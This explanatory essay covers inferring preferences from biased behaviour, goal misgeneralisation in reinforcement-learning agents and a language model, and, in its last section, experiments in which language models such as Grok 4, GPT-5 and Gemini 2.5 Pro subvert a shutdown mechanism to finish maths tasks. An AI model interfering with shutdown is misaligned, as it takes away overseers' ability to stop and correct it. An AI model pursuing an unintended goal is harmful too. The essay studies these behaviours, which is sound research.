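An office worker sets off for lunch along the shortest route to a vegetarian café. Just before reaching it, she passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. Another branch of the same doughnut chain is closer to her office, in a different direction.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this example, on a small grid, to study how an observer can infer what people want when they don't always choose well. If the diner wanted a doughnut from either branch, she should have gone to the nearer one. If she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. At least three explanations fit her route:

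| The diner is | What she wanted | Why she took this route |
|---|---|---|
| Rational and well informed | Doughnuts from this particular branch | It was the best route |
| Misinformed | Doughnuts from either branch | She didn't know that the nearer branch was open |
| Tempted | The café | The doughnuts were close and the café was further away |

The softmax policy allows a fourth explanation, that she went into the shop at random. A policy graph of her lunch breaks would be the same under all four explanations.

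### How a nearby doughnut beats a better lunch

The tempted diner and the walker in the corridor value the future differently. With a constant discount factor, each step towards two rewards raises both values in the same proportion, so their order never changes. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward d steps away is worth its full value divided by 1 + kd, where k measures the person's impatience. This makes nearby rewards especially attractive. Someone might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

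Suppose that k = 1, lunch at the café is worth 20 and a doughnut is worth 11. From the office, the nearer branch is six steps away, the branch on her route is seven and the café is nine.

| Where she is | Nearer branch | Branch on her route | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the office | 11/7 = 1.57 | 11/8 = 1.38 | 20/10 = 2.00 |
| One step from the doughnut shop | – | 11/2 = 5.50 | 20/4 = 5.00 |

The diner sets off for the café because it has the highest value, but changes her mind at the shop door. Evans and colleagues call her *naive* because she doesn't foresee this. A *sophisticated* diner with the same preferences knows she would give in, so she takes an 11-step route that avoids the shop and is worth 20/12 = 1.67 to her. If there were no such route, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop, since she would end up with a doughnut anyway. So even someone who walks straight to the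 nearer doughnut shop may think the café is better.

### Inferring wants, beliefs and temptation together

Evans and colleagues treat five things about the diner as unknown: how much she values each restaurant, what she believes about which ones are open, whether she is naive, sophisticated or free of this bias, how impatient she is, and how random her choices are. They give every value within set limits the same prior probability, calculate the probability of the observed path under each combination, and apply Bayes' rule.

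The path constrains combinations of these unknowns more than any one of them. In the example above, a naive diner with k = 1 takes this route only if a doughnut is worth between 10 and 14 to her. If it were worth less she would walk past, and if it were worth more she would go to the nearer branch. With k = 0.2, the range is 15 to 15.7, so an observer who doesn't know k can't settle on one value for the doughnut.

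Inferring a diner's goals also depends on what she believes. Suppose she takes the longer route to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed. She may be avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. If she did know, her route gives no information about how much she likes noodles.

The researchers compared the model with people in three experiments. In the first, 120 people learned that the diner knew the restaurants well and saw two earlier trips suggesting she preferred the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation for the doughnut trip, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for the detour. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background information. False beliefs and a preference for one particular branch ranked above temptation, both among people and in the model. Temptation explains the path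 only within a narrow range of values, so the model gives it less weight.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw a diner eat doughnuts on two trips and reach the café by the longer route on another. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of people thought so. The margin of error was seven points, so people may have been evenly split. Still, many of them didn't choose the restaurant where she ate most often, which a model that doesn't include temptation would have chosen. As in the maze, agreement with people is weak evidence that the model is right, and Evans and colleagues want future work to find a better standard.

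A bias can make behaviour more informative if the observer understands it. A rational diner who walks to the café shows only that she prefers it, whereas the naive diner with k = 1 shows that the café is worth between 1.4 and 2 times as much to her as a doughnut. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in simulations with eight kinds of bias. Seven of them, at the right strength, revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did if the observer had the correct model of the bias. But an observer who treated a biased agent's mistakes as random sometimes did worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior.

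### A perfect maximiser and a perfect minimiser

Evans and colleagues decided in advance which mistakes a diner could make. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can conclude without deciding this first. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

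They assume that the observer already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. This makes the observer's job as easy as possible, and it means that more observation can't help. If an agent is rational, however, watching it in other environments can remove much of the ambiguity.

Any reward function R is compatible with the diner's policy π, because we can define a planner that ignores R and always returns π. A diner with this planner would act the same way whatever she wanted.

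Reversing the signs also gives a pair that fits. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

If p is a perfect maximiser, −p is a perfect minimiser. Someone who is perfect at getting what she wants therefore behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it. All these pairs predict the diner's route:

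| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Naive and impatient | Café 20, doughnut 11 |
| The reverse of the naive planner | Café −20, doughnut −11 |
| Takes the best immediate action | 1 for each action she in fact takes, 0 for any other |
| Takes the worst immediate action | −1 for each action she in fact takes, 0 for any other |
| Follows her actual policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

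Scientists often prefer the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. The pairs in the last three rows of the table look contrived, but they are among the simplest when measured by *Kolmogorov complexity*, as Armstrong and Mindermann do. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

The argument compares each pair with the policy itself. A program that produces any fitting pair can also produce the policy, because it only has to run the planner on the reward function. This takes a few extra instructions, so

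K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

In the other direction, a program that produces the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce one of the contrived pairs. For example, it can add "ignore the reward" and a reward of zero. So

K(contrived pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant

Together, these mean that no fitting pair can be much simpler than the contrived ones. Reversing a pair's signs also takes only a few instructions, so a sensible pair and its reverse are about equally simple.

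Pairs that are "about equally" simple can still differ greatly in probability. If a simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, a ten-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. But which pair is shorter depends on the programming language, so the difference isn't evidence about the diner. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result fails in some artificial languages, such as one that encodes the sensible pair as a single zero.

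They also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the contrived ones, which would make a preference for simplicity actively harmful. They argue this because a sensible planner has to specify each bias in detail, for instance why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The policy already contains these effects, but not the judgement that they are mistakes, and people from different cultures judge such cases differently. The conjecture isn't needed to show that simplicity fails to separate R from −R.

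### Testing what we assume about mistakes

People judge each other's mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and call these *normative assumptions*. An observer can make these assumptions explicit and test some of them.

The three diners would react differently to changes. If each were told that the nearer branch was open, only the misinformed diner would go there next time. If the doughnut shop moved well away from their route, the tempted diner would reach the café, while the other two would still go for doughnuts. Observing a diner in new situations like these can rule out explanations that make wrong predictions.

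An observer can't rule out the reversed pairs from behaviour alone, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation. To reject the explanation that the diner hates doughnuts and is perfectly bad at avoiding them, the observer has to assume that people are at least somewhat good at getting what they want.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, show how much depends on this assumption. Using simulated agents on 14×14 grids, they trained a neural network to act as the planner while also inferring the reward. Planning with the inferred rewards earned an average of 86% of the maximum true reward when they started from a network trained to plan well, but only 3% when they started from an untrained one.

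Yet on grids with new walls, the version with the untrained start correctly predicted 71% of the moves of naive agents like the tempted diner, compared with 62% for the other version. Someone choosing between the two only by their predictions would therefore have picked the one with the useless reward.

### Learning a bias where the goal is known

Shah and colleagues also tried letting the observer first watch the agent on tasks where its reward is known. Any departure from the best policy on those tasks must come from the planner. The observer learns the planner from 7,000 such tasks, then uses it to infer the reward in 1,000 others. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an agent could earn by using the inferred rewards, averaged over 12 kinds of agent, half of which make random errors.

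| How the observer models the agent | Naive agent | Naive agent with random errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes optimal choices | 86% | 53% | 67% |
| Neural planner, assumes softmax choices | 74% | 77% | 80% |
| Neural planner, learned from known goals | 91% | 99% | 90% |
| Exact planner, assumes nearly optimal choices | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the bias from known goals had the best average. Shah and colleagues nevertheless stress that this method loses some performance because a neural network only approximates planning. For agents that chose optimally, the exact planner reached 98% and the learned one 87%. But the exact planner reached only 9% for agents whose sole fault was random error, so its advantage disappears when its assumption is badly wrong.

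Known goals can also reveal an agent's beliefs. An observer who knows neither has far more to infer than a policy can determine. In the corridor, the policy already leaves the rewards undetermined, and the observer would also have to infer twelve independent probabilities for where the walker thinks each move will lead. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that economists usually fix the beliefs by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. That assumption would rule out the misinformed diner.

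The survey describes a 2025 study of professional tennis players that avoids this ambiguity by assuming that a server wants to win the game, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The researchers could then infer from the direction of the serves how the players thought each choice affected their chances of winning. They also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

This approach works only if the bias carries over from the known tasks to the unknown ones. Shah and colleagues call that a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. An expert tennis server might still misjudge the walk to lunch. Someone also has to decide what the goal of the known task is, which is easier for tennis than for most other activities.

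### Asking her, or looking inside

An observer could ask the diner what she wanted. Evans and colleagues mention people who smoke every day while wishing to quit. These smokers' actions suggest that they want to smoke, and the obvious evidence that they regret it is what they say.

*Preference-based reinforcement learning* uses answers of this kind. As *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the learner sees pairs of trajectories and which one the expert prefers. This adds comparisons between outcomes the person may never have had to choose between. But the answers may depend on when the observer asks. At the office, the tempted diner values the café at 2.00 and the doughnut shop on her route at 1.38, but at the shop door she values the doughnut at 5.50 and the café at 5.00. The observer has to decide which of these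 preferences to treat as her goal.

Speech is a kind of behaviour, so the theorem also applies to it. "I meant to go to the café" could come from a sincere diner or from one who is embarrassed about liking doughnuts. To infer the diner's goal from the statement, we need to assume that people usually know what they want and report it honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that the order of questions changes how people describe their own values, and that people often fail to notice their own biases. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because an experimenter who misunderstood how real people report their preferences would be unable to discover the error.

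The process that produces a choice is also evidence about the agent's goals. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger, and she stays in. She may want the money and trust her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe his bets show he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, her code could show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she stayed in because she expected to win or to lose. This helps only if the observer knows what each part of the code represents, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain in this way.

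### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. A newcomer to the area may try every restaurant before settling on one, so an observer can learn little about what she likes from her early visits. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person under two assumptions about how she learns.

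The weaker assumption is that she has *no regret*, meaning her average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find her best option by predicting that she prefers whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these predictions is at most 1 more than her own.

The observer can't learn how the diner ranks the other restaurants. Suppose she eats at the doughnut shop every day from the start. She has no regret whether she likes only doughnuts or likes every restaurant equally. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so any method of inferring her preferences must be substantially wrong in one of them, however long the observer watches.

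The stronger assumption is that her choices converge to a softmax policy based on her true preferences. Her less frequent choices are then also informative. The observer counts how often she has chosen each option and takes logarithms. If her own errors shrink fast enough, the observer's average error falls roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T choices.

Early exploration still distorts the counts for a while. Suppose she chooses the café half the time on her first 20 visits and 80% of the time after that. With β = 1, her later choices alone imply that the café is better by log 4, or 1.39. After 100 visits, the expected counts are 74 to 26, which give an estimate of 1.05. After 1,000 visits, the estimate is 1.35.

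As in the corridor, the observer must know β, rare choices cause the largest errors, and when choices affect later states, the relative values of the actions don't determine the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that mistakes diminish over time. If the tempted diner gives in every day, she keeps missing out on the café, and an observer who assumes that she has no regret will conclude that she prefers doughnuts.

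### Several people who each know a little

Different people's mistakes can also offset one another. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. A candidate reward must satisfy all of these limits, so adding a demonstrator can rule out candidates but never add any.

The paper proves that this set can come close to the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. This requires the demonstrators together to cover enough of the environment that every seriously wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's limit.

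In one test, 20 demonstrators crossed a 20×20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each knew only one. The score was how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward, where 0 is ideal. With this method, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. With maximum-entropy IRL, it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do most often, including taking the long way round.

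A second test used a small language model and five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The new method ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

These results depend on setting the limits correctly and on the demonstrators sharing the same goal. The tempted diner gets 11 when she could have had 20, a shortfall of 45%. If the observer assumes that she falls short by at most 10%, the method rules out her true preferences. A limit of 45% keeps them but also keeps every reward function under which she simply likes doughnuts. The researchers suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking how well the results hold up, but acknowledge that the true limits may be unknown.

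## A moved coin and a false goal: testing agents in states they have not met

It is rarely practical to move a doughnut shop to find out what a diner wants, but researchers can rearrange a video game as they like. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this with CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Ward and colleagues later used the same game to illustrate their test of intent.

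The player starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and monsters, and earns 10 points for touching a coin, which ends the level. Nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent, a neural network that saw only the picture on the screen, practised for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels and learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

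Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent in new conditions keeps its skills but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. The term doesn't cover an agent that breaks down. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show the difference in *Goal Misgeneralization* with an agent that had learned to follow an expert around a set of coloured spheres. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the guide skilfully and kept losing points.

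### Which states separate the two goals

In the training levels, moving right is the best action in the same states whether the agent wants the coin or the end of the level:

| State | Best move to get the coin | Best move to reach the end | Occurs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ground, no coin in view | Right | Right | Yes |
| Monster ahead | Jump right | Jump right | Yes |
| Coin ahead, next to the end wall | Right | Right | Yes |
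| Coin ahead, halfway along the level | Right | Right | No |
| Coin behind the agent | Left | Right | No |

A policy graph of the training levels could contain only the first three rows, so the dominant-action region of "right" would be the same for both goals. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the intended one. All of the training levels were non-distinguishing. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if the training environment doesn't separate two goals, the agent may pursue the wrong one elsewhere.

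The fourth row shows that moving the coin may not be enough. An agent running along the ground will touch any coin in its path, whatever its goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that switched at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, so the agent's score alone doesn't show that it usually pursues the coin.

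The gap is too large to be chance over so many levels, but Armstrong and colleagues think it probably reflects the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. Better evidence comes from a level where the agent had passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind the agent. This situation matches the fifth row of the table, where the two goals require opposite moves.

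### How many moved coins it takes

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue the coin, and randomizing it in more levels increased this further.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the moved coin as its example of goal misgeneralisation. Later work shows that the 2% figure does not hold generally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in mazes where it was usually in one corner. With ordinary training, the agents went to the corner wherever the cheese was, unless it was elsewhere in at least about 10% of levels. In another game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

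They also prove that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal when only a small share of levels distinguish the two goals. Suppose the most reward an agent can get in a level is 1, and 2% of levels distinguish the goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 0.02 per level on average. If training stops when an agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average score, it may produce this agent.

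Their remedy is to train more often on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese does worst where the cheese has moved, so it trains on more of those levels. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible score exactly, was robust at every share of moved-cheese levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. But in a more complex game with keys and chests, a version that had to estimate the best score did worse than ordinary training.

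Armstrong and colleagues asked a person to choose the goal. Their company's proprietary algorithm used the training data and 50 new levels without rewards to propose two reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. The person looked at a picture illustrating each and chose the coin. This identified the goal the designers had meant, which the training levels had not done. After further training on the chosen reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

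### A different goal, several goals or a habit?

Moving the coin shows that "get the coin" is a poor description of what the agent was doing, but not which description is right. The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

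The agent's network had two outputs, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. An observer who treated the critic as a record of what the agent wanted would have wrongly predicted, every time, that the agent would stop at the wall.

Moving right might be a goal or just a habit. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing *agents*, which pursue some reward, with *devices*, which follow a fixed rule. They calculate how probable a path is under each hypothesis, averaged over many possible rewards or rules. On a 20×20 grid, a path to the target's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent. That probability was 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route.

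They calculated this for paths they had constructed on the grid, because the method quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The devices on the grid responded only to things directly in front of them. "Go right, and jump if something is in the way" is a similar rule, and it might explain much of what the CoinRun agent did. A level whose only route to the end starts with a detour to the left would test this, since an agent heading for the end should take the detour and one following the rule should get stuck.

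Mazes often require such detours. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes with cheese in the top right corner, and it went to that corner in new mazes even when the cheese was elsewhere. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied an agent trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top right 5×5 squares. It went to the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 test mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner.

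Mini and colleagues predicted the agent's choice 82.4% of the time using only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the routes divided. They conclude that the agent had several goals and that the situation determined which one it pursued. "It wants the corner" and "it wants the cheese" would both be wrong as general descriptions.

They also found evidence for the cheese goal inside the network. Halfway through it, 11 of 128 channels were active near the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a different maze. The agent's most probable move changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in that maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. This didn't work for every location, and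 moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

An altered state can also make a habit look like a wrong goal. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, trained agents in a maze with a green and a purple exit. A signal at the start showed which exit would earn a reward. The agents learned to take one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. They could then use their position to choose the exit, without remembering the signal. When the researchers added ice that pushed the agents onto the other path, the agents could no longer choose the correct exit.

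When such an agent slides across and heads for the purple exit after a green signal, it is probably still trying to reach the rewarded exit but relying on a clue that has stopped working. Someone watching might instead think it wanted purple.

### Yellow or line-shaped?

Langosco and colleagues also tested an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. This looks like a preference for colour over shape.

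Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that the original game shrank its images so much that lines disappeared about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. After they redrew the objects to remove this difference, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

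A computer image stores yellow as red plus green. An agent that had learned to look for the green component would recognise a green line but not a red one, and an agent that looked for red would do the reverse. The component an agent used depended on the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a network's starting weights and its training levels. Colour accounts for much of the variation, but not all. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape too.

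The question "Colour or shape?" was therefore misleading, since many of the agents seem to have been looking for something that was neither "yellow" nor "a line". Ward and colleagues state that their test of intent assumes that the observer and the agent model the world in the same way. That assumption was false for these agents, but the original test still gave a clear result.

### A language model and a useless key

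Language models can also learn the wrong lesson from examples that don't distinguish two goals. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model, ten examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, in which the computer asked for each value before answering. When the model then had to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?"

Arghal and colleagues studied goals more systematically in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it a text picture of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 and from completely open to mazes without loops. The model always chose an optimal move on open grids, but only 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as it would have if the model had a habit of going right.

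They then added objects that looked like goals. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, leaving the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. 97.2% of its moves were optimal, and 75% of the rest were towards the key.

In a third kind of grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Because that route was no longer than the other, this is weak evidence of a goal, as it was when the traffic-light agent went left on yellow. The model reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (71.4% compared with 75.5%), but with only about 100 runs of each, the difference could be due to chance.

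Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that its instructions don't always override this association. The model might also have gone to the key in case it needed one, because the prompt had explained what keys and doors were for. Making the detour longer would show how many extra steps the model would take to reach the key.

### What the internal evidence added

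A wrong goal, a misread grid and a failure to work out a route can all cause the same bad move. To help tell these causes apart, Arghal and colleagues used their classifiers to decode what was in each square from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason.

The best classifiers identified about 70% of squares correctly. Simpler linear ones managed only 39.1% on 11×11 grids, where the best reached 75.7%. The decoded maps were blurred, with several squares marked as the goal, but the most likely position was on average less than two steps from the true one. Walls were less clear. The researchers then calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with what the model did:

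| Grid | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Few obstacles (density 0.2) | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Maze without loops (density 1.0) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 57.9% of the model's mistakes would have been good moves if the decoded map had been accurate. This suggests that the model was often pursuing the right goal with an inaccurate map of the grid. But some mistakes would match a map by chance. On an open grid, two of the four moves usually lead towards any given square, so roughly half of the mistakes would look like good moves even on a map with the goal in a random place. The figure for grids with few obstacles, 88.4%, is well above that, but the 37.4% for mazes is much weaker evidence.

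The decoded maps also explained the model's moves less well overall than the real grid did. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several possible positions, the maps explained more moves than the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

Another classifier predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before. Before the model reasoned, the classifier got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of runs. Guessing each move at random would succeed in 0.1%, though this is an easy baseline to beat because routes often continue in the same direction.

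None of this shows that the model used the map to choose its moves. The researchers replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they did it in every layer at once. Replacing activity in single layers, at the positions where they had read the map, had no effect. The evidence for the cheese channels is stronger, because changing those channels changed where the agent went.

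The classifiers also had no category for keys, so although they helped explain why the model missed its assigned goal, they couldn't show whether it treated the useless key as another goal.

### Does a goal depend on who is looking?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from an agent's behaviour or from its internals. Behavioural methods depend on how the observer defines the goal, and internal methods assume that a goal is a state inside the agent that a classifier can find.

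In CoinRun, "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "move right" all fitted what the agent did in the training levels, and each new test ruled out only some of these descriptions. "Move right" could still mean "move right until the level ends" or "move right unless something is chasing me", and no series of tests will exclude every such refinement.

They also imagine a mouse that looks for cheese but knows only that it is looking for something yellow. Its goal depends partly on its surroundings, because looking for something yellow leads it to cheese only where yellow and cheese occur together. In a real example, the agents that looked for the red or green component of a yellow line found the line as long as nothing else in the maze had that component.

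The grid-world study is open to a different objection. Arghal and colleagues calculated the best route to the assigned goal on the decoded map, so they assumed the goal and tested whether the model pursued it. This method could not have revealed a goal they hadn't thought of.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other arguments have less force here. They point out that if a maze contains no cheese, every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering looks the same as searching. The useless key on one of two equal routes raises the same difficulty, but a grid where reaching the key takes extra steps solves it. They also argue that the calculations become intractable when two agents respond to each other. That matters for the cooks in the kitchen, but each of these agents was alone.

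To test the internal approach, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and tried to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways. This is a good reason to doubt that one detector could find goals in every network. But Mini and colleagues needed to understand only one network, and they could check their interpretation by redirecting that network.

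The best reply is that the observer chooses which goals to test, but the agent's behavior determines whether they fit. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate goals. If the CoinRun agent wanted to reach the wall, we would expect it to stop there. It went through all 114 times, and would have done so whoever was watching. Two descriptions may be equally good if they make the same predictions in every situation, but these two made different predictions.

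Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, so the remaining disagreement is partly about what to do next. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls for precise definitions of goals and beliefs, and notes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather run agents in realistic simulations and observe features such as persistence, without first defining the agents' goals.

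Simulations are a sensible way to look for dangerous behaviour, but someone has to decide what to simulate. Langosco and colleagues could have run another 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end without learning anything more about the agent's goal. They moved the coin because they already had two candidate goals in mind.

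## Language models that resist shutdown: competing explanations of one action

Some language models have interfered with a mechanism that was about to switch them off partway through a task. Like running to the right in CoinRun, this action has several possible explanations. The model's goal may be to stay on for its own sake, or to finish the task. Or it may have interpreted unclear instructions to mean that the task comes first. Researchers have tried to choose between these explanations by changing the conditions and seeing when resistance is most probable.

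### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) counts a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The state s in this experiment is everything the model has read, including how much of the task remains and what its instructions say about shutdown. Running the model many times from the same state gives an estimate of π(resist|s), the probability that it resists in that state.

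*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the group's full results, from more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. The rate varied widely between models and changed when the instructions to allow shutdown were stronger or clearer. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, some models did so up to 97% of the time (95% confidence interval, 96% to 98%).

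That is the highest rate for any combination of model and wording, so it is a poor guide to the typical model. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* treats one model separately and suggests that most of the results for the other twelve are evidence against widespread resistance. It accepts that some leading systems may already resist shutdown in some situations, but asks whether this supports the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A maths test provides little evidence for that claim, since nothing serious depends on whether the model finishes.

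Schlatter and colleagues' most surprising result was that models were consistently *less* likely to obey the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down" when it was in the *system prompt* than when it was in the user's prompt. Developers use the system prompt to set general rules for a model, while users write prompts with particular requests. Developers normally want the system prompt to have more authority, so moving the instruction there should have made models more obedient.

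None of the three explanations predicts this. A model that valued its survival would have no obvious reason to respond differently depending on where the instruction was. If unclear priorities were the whole problem, putting the instruction in the more authoritative place should have helped. Perhaps models give more weight to a specific request from the user than to a general rule they read earlier. If so, they rank their instructions, but not in the order their developers intended.

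### What each explanation predicts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table compares the results with the predictions. Most of the percentages come from about 1,000 runs.

| What the model was told | Strong self-preservation | Finishing the task | Unclear instructions | Runs in which it complied at once |
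|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown will interrupt the task | Resists | Resists | Resists | 7% |
| Also, that it must allow the shutdown | Resists | May resist | May resist | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown matters more than the task | Resists | Resists if finishing matters more to it than obeying | Complies | 100% |
| Also, that its machine will be wiped and a newer model will replace it | Resists more | No change | No change | 100% |
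| To shut down only after finishing the task | Resists | Complies | Complies | 100% |

The 7% in the first row is the share of runs in which Gemini asked for the next problem. The DeepMind team counted any other response as a failure to comply, including attempts by Gemini to save its work or hand in its answers early, so Gemini did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Schlatter and colleagues counted only successful resistance, so the two teams' rates are not comparable.

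Resistance was most probable in the first row, but every explanation predicts resistance there, so that row cannot distinguish between them. The last row is much more informative. If Gemini had a strong desire to stay on, finishing the maths problems would not have removed it. The fourth row also counts against self-preservation, because a threat of permanent replacement made no difference.

Gemini's written reasoning supports the same explanation. Whenever it failed to comply after a warning, its reasoning cited the need to complete its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. Given the same clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in more than 500 runs each. The DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance.

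### Does obedience rule out a weaker tendency?

Palisade had meanwhile tested clearer instructions of its own, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's wordings, they worked less well than the team's own. The two teams' results are therefore compatible, but compliance depended on the exact wording of the override. Ambiguity also doesn't easily explain the 97% figure, since "don't interfere" is a clear instruction, though it may have left open whether obeying it mattered more than finishing the problems.

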